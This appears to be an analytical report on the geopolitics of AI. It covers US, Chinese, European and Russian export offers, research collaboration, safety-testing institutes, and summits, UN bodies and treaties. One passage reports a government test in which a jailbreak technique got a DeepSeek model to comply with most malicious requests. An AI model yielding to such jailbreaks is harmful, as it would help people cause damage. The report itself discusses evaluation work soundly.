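Paraguay offers hydroelectric power and minerals. Its president, Santiago Peña, said the country would stop being a consumer of technology and become a producer. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos incorporó a Paraguay a la declaración Pax Silica* (2026), the American announcement included no projects, sums, deadlines or companies. ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026) reports one agreement, under which the American company Crusoe may build a data centre with a local partner. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology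 a supplier transfers. By that measure, a data centre that uses Paraguayan electricity but is not run by Paraguayans would not make the country a producer.

Other projects are modest or contested. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, cited a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama as one of the tangible results, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against a planned technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields.

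Partners may also give up some freedom to regulate. In June 2026, 35 countries endorsed a separate statement on AI, committing to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", in the words of MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). If one of these countries later wanted to make safety tests mandatory, the United States would probably cite the statement in objecting.

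On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls the protection of AI supply chains a shared endeavour. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists the declaration's five planned working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on "pro-innovation" policy. Singapore signed, but a day later Washington released the rule that requires a licence for advanced AI chips going there, so signing does not guarantee unrestricted access to these chips.

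Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports that the State Department says Pax Silica "is not about isolating others". Critics in China see a bloc that shuts outsiders out of advanced technology, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Pax Silica's membership supports the State Department's claim better than the export programme's terms do, because India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

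### What China gives away and what it sells

Chinese developers reach many foreign users without a contract. Ministries, companies and students can download Qwen and DeepSeek models for free, usually under a licence that allows commercial use.

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, is a better measure. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of that traffic over roughly the same period, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who switch between models, so they are probably quicker than a hospital or a bank to try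 new ones.

Use also varies widely between countries. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 43 per cent in Russia and 18 per cent in Ethiopia. OpenAI does not offer its services in Belarus or Russia, so DeepSeek's share there partly reflects a lack of alternatives. The Ethiopian figure is better evidence that a free product can win customers.

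An open-weight model lets users keep their data at home, but they take on the developer's choices. Chinese rules on political content shape how Chinese models answer, although users can retrain them. Security is another concern. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, found that when it used a common technique for getting round a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

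Chinese companies also sell services abroad. Alibaba announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands in September 2025. Huawei contracted in 2019 to build a national data centre in Kenya, financed by a concessional Chinese loan. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* describes Huawei as expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America. Huawei has few AI chips to spare, though. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it was offering customers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of an older type.

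China also competes through training and diplomacy. In September 2024 it promised developing countries ten AI courses by the end of 2025, and it has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The courses introduce officials to Chinese suppliers and Chinese ideas about regulation, though ten are too few to train a country's engineers.

### Europe's offer

The EU has little AI to export apart from Mistral's models, so it offers money and access. Global Gateway, its foreign investment programme, had mobilised €306 billion by October 2025, according to the European Commission, which expected to reach €400 billion by 2027. These totals include loans and private money for railways, power lines and clinics, and they give almost no indication of how much goes to AI. Under its digital strategy of June 2025, the EU also promised partners a "Tech Business Offer" that combines AI computing sites,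 secure networks and digital public services.

In October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body chose six non-members, including Switzerland, Britain, Serbia and Moldova, to host "antennas" of its AI factories. These antennas are local offices through which researchers and startups can use European supercomputers remotely. The EU's proposed cloud law would also let companies from like-minded countries serve sensitive parts of its public sector if the Commission recognised their governments as trustworthy.

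A partner gains that recognition mainly by changing its laws, for instance on data protection. Brussels therefore rewards some kinds of regulation, while Washington asks partners to avoid strict rules. The two groups of partners still overlap. ABC Color lists the EU's members as participants in Pax Silica, though not all 27 can have signed individually if there are only 26 signatories.

### Russia's "sovereign AI"

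One aim of Russia's AI law of July 2026 is to promote Russian models abroad. Alexander Vedyakhin, a deputy head of Sber, told Reuters in June that the bank hoped to find customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, among governments that would like a national AI system but lack the money to develop one. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs.

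President Vladimir Putin presents the issue as a matter of independence. At a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, he said that Russia must set the safety requirements for its models itself, according to *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik. Vedomosti reports that he also spoke about foreign values in AI and the danger that somebody abroad could "press a button". Kazakhstan's president, who attended, would probably recognise that danger as a customer, because his country has bought Nvidia chips and had to wait for them.

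The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* examines what a customer would control. The law does not specify whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model to run and modify, or only a connection to a service in Russia. It also does not specify who would manage updates, filters and customer data, or who could suspend the service. If the model ran in Russia, the provider would be subject to Russian surveillance law.

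The law's definition makes this worse, because it ties "sovereign" and "national" models to data centres in Russia. Read literally, the definition would exclude a copy running in Addis Ababa, and a copy that met it would leave Ethiopia's data in Russia.

Russia also lacks the hardware to supply many customers. Its recorded imports of graphics processors and similar chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the Atlantic Council, though these omit some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* puts the country's AI software market at 25 billion roubles in 2025, or about $318 million. That is about 1 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue from sovereign AI, although Nvidia's figure covers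 mostly chips rather than software.

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's weak position in AI on the concentration of political power, which in his view always leads to technological stagnation. China's progress in AI is hard to reconcile with that theory, and sanctions, emigration and low investment explain Russia's position without it.

Russia's best asset is diplomatic. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, credits it with an international AI alliance of 28 countries, and Defense One (2025) published a warning that Russia was using BRICS to build a parallel AI ecosystem. But joining an alliance commits a government to little, and one that wants a model to repeat its official line can adapt Qwen for free. Russians themselves use DeepSeek heavily. Sber's offer best suits governments that have no engineers of their own and already buy Russian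 banking or security systems.

Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, thinks authoritarian states influence global AI governance more subtly, by spreading the idea of AI sovereignty. That may be true of Moscow's diplomacy, but the idea has other origins. Yew and colleagues trace one to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada claimed ownership and control of data about their people.

### One buyer, several suppliers

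The United Arab Emirates shows how a rich customer deals with competing suppliers. Its main AI company, G42, once relied partly on Chinese technology. In December 2023, under American pressure, G42's chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware. The company's technology fund then sold its shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

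In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati leadership announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the Emiratis promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. That November the US government licensed up to 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of its reported annual share. American companies had separate licences for their own data centres in the UAE.

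The Emirates did not commit to one country's AI models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, which they had built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen and ran on American chips. The university later switched to its own base model. Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, and the Emirates had already agreed to fund a large AI campus in France. The Emirates has been a member of BRICS since 2024.

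The Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) links the initiative to stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. So the country gave up Chinese hardware at its leading company and much of its discretion over who may use its chips, but kept Chinese models, French partnerships and its membership of BRICS alongside Russia and China.

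Poorer buyers have less freedom to choose their chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement within a day or so, after Washington warned that using those chips could break American export rules. But Malaysia continued to host both American and Chinese cloud companies.

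### Separate blocs or mixed suppliers

The world is dividing into blocs more in chips than in models. Washington can refuse to license exports of Nvidia processors, but other countries can download Chinese models such as Qwen without its approval. Even in Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, the national language model project, SEA-LION, released a version built on Qwen in November 2025. Belarus and Cuba look more like members of a Chinese bloc, but American restrictions had already limited their choice.

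Most of the evidence that buyers mix American and Chinese AI comes from 2025, before the export programme had named any consortium. American packages that exclude Chinese models could change this if buyers adopt them in full. The main sign of such a change would be a government that buys a package and also stops using Chinese models elsewhere.

A complete split would make common safety standards harder to reach and less useful. Each bloc could agree on tests among its own members, though Pax Silica's members have so far promised light regulation and secure supply chains, not common tests for dangerous models. Even with such tests, an open-weight model released in one bloc would reach computers in the other. Putin's insistence that Russia sets its own requirements also suggests that common standards would be hard to reach.

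Countries that buy AI from rival powers have a practical reason to want a single standard. A ministry in Abu Dhabi that uses both an American and a Chinese model can run the same test on each to see whether it leaks data or helps with a cyberattack, then compare the results. If several such customers asked for the same test, companies would benefit from having to pass it only once. But these customers can also play suppliers off against each other, and a supplier that fears losing a contract may drop its safety conditions.

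Buyers have this influence only over products they pay for. The developer of a free open-weight model loses no revenue when a foreign ministry rejects it, and cannot recall copies already in use. Buyers may therefore push cloud services and chatbots towards common standards, but open-weight models would have to be tested before publication, and requiring that would be up to the developer's own government.

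## Research ties and shared work on AI safety

Two governments are more likely to accept the same safety tests if their scientists know each other's methods, and joint research is one way to learn them. American and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but growth in this joint work slowed around 2019. Russia has lost most of its official research links with the West since 2022. Shared work on AI safety continues, though the main network of government testing institutes includes neither China nor Russia.

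### Who writes papers with whom

Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counted 9,660 AI papers with American and Chinese co-authors in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. A later edition of Stanford HAI's index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), put the rise between 2020 and 2021 at 2.1 per cent, the smallest since 2010. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and described the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that US–China partnership in their data peaked in 2019.

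The share of joint papers can fall without any drop in cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese scientists' output in a field grows from 100,000 papers to 200,000, while their papers with foreign co-authors grow from 25,000 to 40,000. The joint share falls from 25 to 20 per cent, although the number of joint papers grows by 60 per cent. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds a similar pattern in China between 2018 and 2022, when the internationally co-authored share fell in all 20 fields studied, largely because domestic research grew faster. The share fell least in engineering (2.7 percentage points) and most in psychology (17.3 points), which is hard to explain by security rules aimed at sensitive technology.

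Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examine whether two countries work together more than their size would predict. In 2021 France co-wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but these made up only 5 per cent of Italy's collaborations and almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's. To account for such differences in size, the researchers took nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and compared the links between countries with those in random networks, in which each country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers. They call a link significant if it is more than two standard deviations stronger than the random networks would predict.

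By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021 and China with 17, but the two had no significant tie with each other. Their joint papers had multiplied since 2000, but by less than the growth of their research would predict. Other countries moved in different directions:

| Trend up to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
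| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China | Russia, Brazil, Australia, Spain |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

Some of these placements are uncertain, since another part of the analysis counts Australia and Spain among the countries that moved closer to both the United States and China. The EU is less of a bloc in research than in trade, because its most productive countries have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with one another. France and Italy could pass knowledge between American and Chinese researchers, but nothing in the data suggests that the EU as a whole does so.

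### Prosecutions, visas and funding

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. According to The Wire China, it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whom they had accused of hiding ties to China, and the department ended the programme a month later. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that the downturn in joint research coincided with such policies. Timing alone is weak evidence that the policies caused the downturn, since the pandemic also stopped most travel in 2020.

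Researchers describe effects that may not show up in paper counts. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

For years the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that China can also bar its citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break its export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. The Biden administration narrowed the science agreement between the two governments,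 which has covered only basic research since its renewal in December 2024.

Visa limits probably affect newcomers more than people already in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who, in 2019, worked at American institutions and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 87 were still doing research at American universities or companies, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The sample covers only established researchers, so it cannot be used to estimate how many students never came.

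A larger Carnegie China study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang also covers newcomers. It tracked 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40 per cent of the total. InfoCom reports that the share working in China rose from 27 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 per cent. Among those with a first degree from China, the share working there rose from 57 to 69 per cent. Ma and Yang think better opportunities in China and American entry barriers both probably contributed, but their figures don't show how much each mattered. *The two-horse AI talent race* in the Hindustan Times points out that the sample includes only authors who keep online profiles of their education and jobs.

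In March 2026 a sanctions rule at NeurIPS quickly damaged scientific ties with China. The conference's 2026 handbook excluded institutions under a wide range of American restrictions, including Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had stopped funding members' attendance, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Even after the organisers withdrew the rule, the association refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS that year as academic achievements. One former area chair said that many of his colleagues would not submit papers for fear of looking "politically incorrect".

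### Russia's isolation

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* sets out the corrected rule, which excludes only people and organisations on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals, and their affiliates. US law bars the conference from providing them with services such as peer review. The correction readmitted Huawei but not Sber, Russia's largest AI developer, which has been on the list since April 2022.

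Western research institutions began cutting ties with Russia as soon as it invaded Ukraine. A day after the invasion, MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech, a research university near Moscow that it had helped to found. In March 2022 the European Commission suspended research cooperation with Russian organisations, and in June the US government told its agencies to wind down joint projects with Russian state research institutions. These measures apply mainly to institutions, so individual Russian researchers can still write papers with Western colleagues, but they have little chance of getting Western public funding for the work.

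Russia had already moved closer to China in AI research by 2021, according to Gallo and colleagues. Isolation from the West gives Russian researchers another reason to turn to China, but these data end before the invasion of Ukraine and cannot show whether researchers have done so.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask where joint work would be least dangerous. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though Americans do most of this research without foreign co-authors. The paper counts both parallel work towards a common goal and joint projects as cooperation. It identifies four risks:

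- Advancing the frontier: safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves both its behaviour and its performance.
- Helping the rival catch up: the rival may gain more than the leader, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment shared along the way.
- Exposing secrets: the work may touch on other sensitive technology. To estimate the damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, researchers may need to know how those networks work.
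- Creating opportunities for harm: a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research for each risk:

| | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival | Exposing secrets | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal/moderate | minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
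| Infrastructure | minimal/moderate | minimal/moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal/moderate | minimal/moderate | moderate | minimal/moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry the least risk because their content is mostly common knowledge. Verification means checking a claim about a system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. The parties can limit these checks to agreed facts, but a rival who helps design the method could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the method's code and paying people to find flaws in it.

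Sharing infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is riskier because a partner could use it for other work. Evaluations measure what a model can do, which requires techniques for drawing out its full ability. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its results on many tasks. A rival that learned better techniques could use them to improve its own systems. Tests for biological or cyber dangers also contain specialist knowledge.

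Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. Their ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, two of whom work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists. The study assesses the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits to later work. This omission matters most for protocols, because partners who write down what they both already know learn little from each other. The study does not rate alignment research, which Rendall and colleagues thought the most promising kind to share. The example of human feedback suggests that some alignment research would carry more risk than protocols, because the technique can also make a rival's models more useful.

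### The network of testing institutes

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models and improve the tests. In November 2024 several of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

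In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The American institute, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The network's new name describes its technical work more precisely but leaves out safety, the purpose of that work.

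The network's joint tests have served more as practice in measurement than as checks on dangerous models. In a 2024 pilot, members used software from the British and Singaporean institutes to run the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and see whether their results agreed. A second exercise in 2025 tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and a third tested AI agents.

Small differences in test method can greatly change a result. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20 per cent. One that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

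In July 2026 the network's members completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's abilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a group of existing universities and research bodies rather than a state agency that tests models before release. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would complicate any sharing of unpublished work. Russia's nearest equivalent is the Institute for System Programming, which has been proposed as the tester of the country's "sovereign" and "national" models.

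### Expert dialogues and the International AI Safety Report

Scientists from countries outside the network can still meet unofficially. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Diplomats call such meetings track II because the participants do not speak for their governments. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues later judged one of the two areas most suitable for cooperation.

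The participants can speak more frankly than officials, but they cannot commit anyone to act. Participants who advise governments may pass the group's statements on to them, though it is hard to trace a particular policy to a particular meeting.

The International AI Safety Report has more official support. Britain organised it and Bengio chairs it. The interim edition of May 2024 involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN, but not Russia. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations. It reviews published research on what AI can do and what could go wrong, so it needs no secret data, which makes it one of the safest forms of cooperation. Officials in Washington and Beijing can start from the same summary of the evidence, but no government has to act on the findings. Bucknall and colleagues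 also warn that political pressure could distort such reviews.

### Keeping China and Russia out, or letting them in

China's absence limits the network most in testing Chinese models before release. Members can download and test Qwen or DeepSeek models, but only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. Before then, only the developer, its chosen partners or its government can test a model. China's binding assessments deal largely with speech, so Chinese testers might gain a lot from the network's experience with cyber and biological dangers. In return, members could learn about models that Chinese companies have not released.

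Exclusion also makes a later agreement harder. Bucknall and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to trust a verification method that their own experts helped to build. If the network and China develop separate tests for several years, negotiators will first have to agree on whose results to accept. Russia's absence matters less because its companies are far from the frontier, but it leaves members with fewer contacts who could explain an incident involving a Russian system.

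Including China could expose members' most sensitive tests. FedScoop describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale withheld the questions from developers because models can learn the answers to widely shared tests. Even within the network, Canada's institute argues for withholding details of chemical, biological and cyber tests, according to AISI. If Chinese officials attended every meeting, members might stop sharing the information they now exchange. Including Russia would raise the same problem, and full membership would also be hard to reconcile with Western sanctions.

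Members and newcomers might also disagree about what counts as safe, since the Chinese and Russian tests extend to political and moral values. If either country demanded that the guidance include such criteria, democratic members would have to refuse, and work on common tests could stall.

The network could limit these risks by admitting China only to work on published methods. Chinese and American institutes could each run the same public test on the same open-weight model and compare the results, without giving each other access to any private system. The network's 2024 pilot was much like this. Members would keep tests for weapons-related knowledge in a smaller group. Beijing might refuse such a limited role. The arrangement would also not cover the unreleased models that worry governments most, but it would show whether the two countries can get the same result when they test the same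 model.

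## Summits, the United Nations and treaties

The network of testing institutes excludes China and Russia. Larger gatherings include more of the four powers but commit them to less. Since 2023 governments have agreed on more than a dozen international texts on AI. Two of them are treaties, and neither requires a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market.

| Text | United States | European Union | China | Russia | Binding? |
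|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Seoul summit statements (2024) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| New Delhi summit declaration (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | signed | signed | no | no | on states that ratify it |
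| Two General Assembly resolutions (2024) | yes | member states | yes | yes | no |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | let the resolution pass, then voted against the panel's members | member states | yes | yes | no |
| Military AI, The Hague (2023) | yes | many member states | yes | no | no |
| Military AI, US-led declaration (2023) | yes | many member states | no | no | no |
| Military AI, Seoul (2024) | yes | many member states | no | no | no |
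| Military AI, A Coruña (2026) | no | some member states | no | no | no |
| BRICS statement on AI (2025) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | no | no | yes | yes | a treaty, with no known duties concerning models |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the risks together. They set no tests or deadlines, and nobody checks what each government has done since. Britain did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine the year before.

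At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, for reasons that remain unclear. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the most specific promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance.

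### The refusal in Paris

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the programme to include public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and global governance. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement. The signatories supported AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and wanted to narrow digital divides, limit AI's energy use and coordinate international governance better. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

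The American and British governments had nearly opposite complaints. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, criticised the EU's digital rules and advised other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The Trump administration, then three weeks old, had already revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. A British government spokesman said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on cybersecurity and sustainability, and denied that it was following Washington.

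Britain's stated reason is credible because three days later it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute, though some observers suspected that the government wanted to please Trump. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also thought the summit had missed an opportunity to deal with the risks of advanced AI.

A year later, the United States signed a summit text it found easier to accept. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration alongside China, Russia, the EU and more than 80 others. No outside body can enforce the declaration, which consists mainly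 of voluntary work on access, skills and energy efficiency, and its signatories stressed respect for national sovereignty.

### The G7 and the Council of Europe

Smaller groups have written more detailed texts. In October 2023 the G7, in which the EU takes part, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima AI Process. Under the voluntary code, developers should test models before and after release, report the models' limits, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2025 companies have been able to describe their compliance in a questionnaire published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China has never belonged to the G7, and the other members excluded Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea.

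G7 leaders now give the code less attention. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but that the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed supply chains and sharing incident reports. They also had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

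The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to challenge its effects. Governments may apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. National security activities are exempt. Each party must set up its own oversight body and report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors or courts.

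The EU and the Biden administration both signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, but a signature alone does not bind a country to carry out a treaty, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and China is not a member and did not take part in the negotiations. Joining the convention would also commit China to standards of democracy and free expression that conflict with the content rules it imposes on chatbots.

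### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In 2024 China declined to endorse the more detailed "blueprint" from the second summit, in Seoul, which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States also launched its own declaration in February 2023. Nearly 60 countries, but not China or Russia, have since endorsed it and so promised, for example, to review AI weapons for legality, test them and be able to switch them off.

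At the third summit on military AI, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. The United States and China did not sign. Each signatory checks its own compliance, and rivals cannot see whether its army has tested its software. Russia prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in a UN expert group in Geneva, where it can block any result because the group works by consensus. In December 2024, Russia was one of two countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

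### The UN resolutions and the scientific panel

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024. The United States drafted one on safe and trustworthy AI for development, China drafted the other on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and each co-sponsored the other's resolution. The Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Beijing also uses when objecting to export controls. The United States could accept this wording because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, which no court enforces.

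In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies with resolution 79/325, also by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was to summarise the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance was to let governments discuss it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes US opposition to them in the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's official launch in September. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and the EU's members in favour. The two votes against came from the United States and from Paraguay, which joined Pax Silica eight months later. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

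The panel's 40 members, chosen by the UN from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months and that reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel's wide membership gives its findings a legitimacy that the British-organised International AI Safety Report cannot have, but the world now has two similar reviews led by Bengio.

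### The Dialogue of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Six months of consultations had already shown a disagreement over priorities. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since the United States and China have most of the world's known AI computing power. Most of the other 191 UN members have no frontier developers to regulate, so they ask for access.

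Human rights divided the speakers too. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. Japan's statement also left out human rights, so the split was not simply between democracies and autocracies.

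The EU sent a senior Commission official, Roberto Viola, who asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The American speaker, an adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, growth and liberty. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, found the United States and China present but reluctant to make collective commitments. He attributes this to the lack of a shared aim comparable to the internet's, which was that any network should be able to connect to any other. The comparison is probably too generous to the internet, because engineers had settled its basic design before most governments took an interest, whereas governments came to AI when it was already a source of power.

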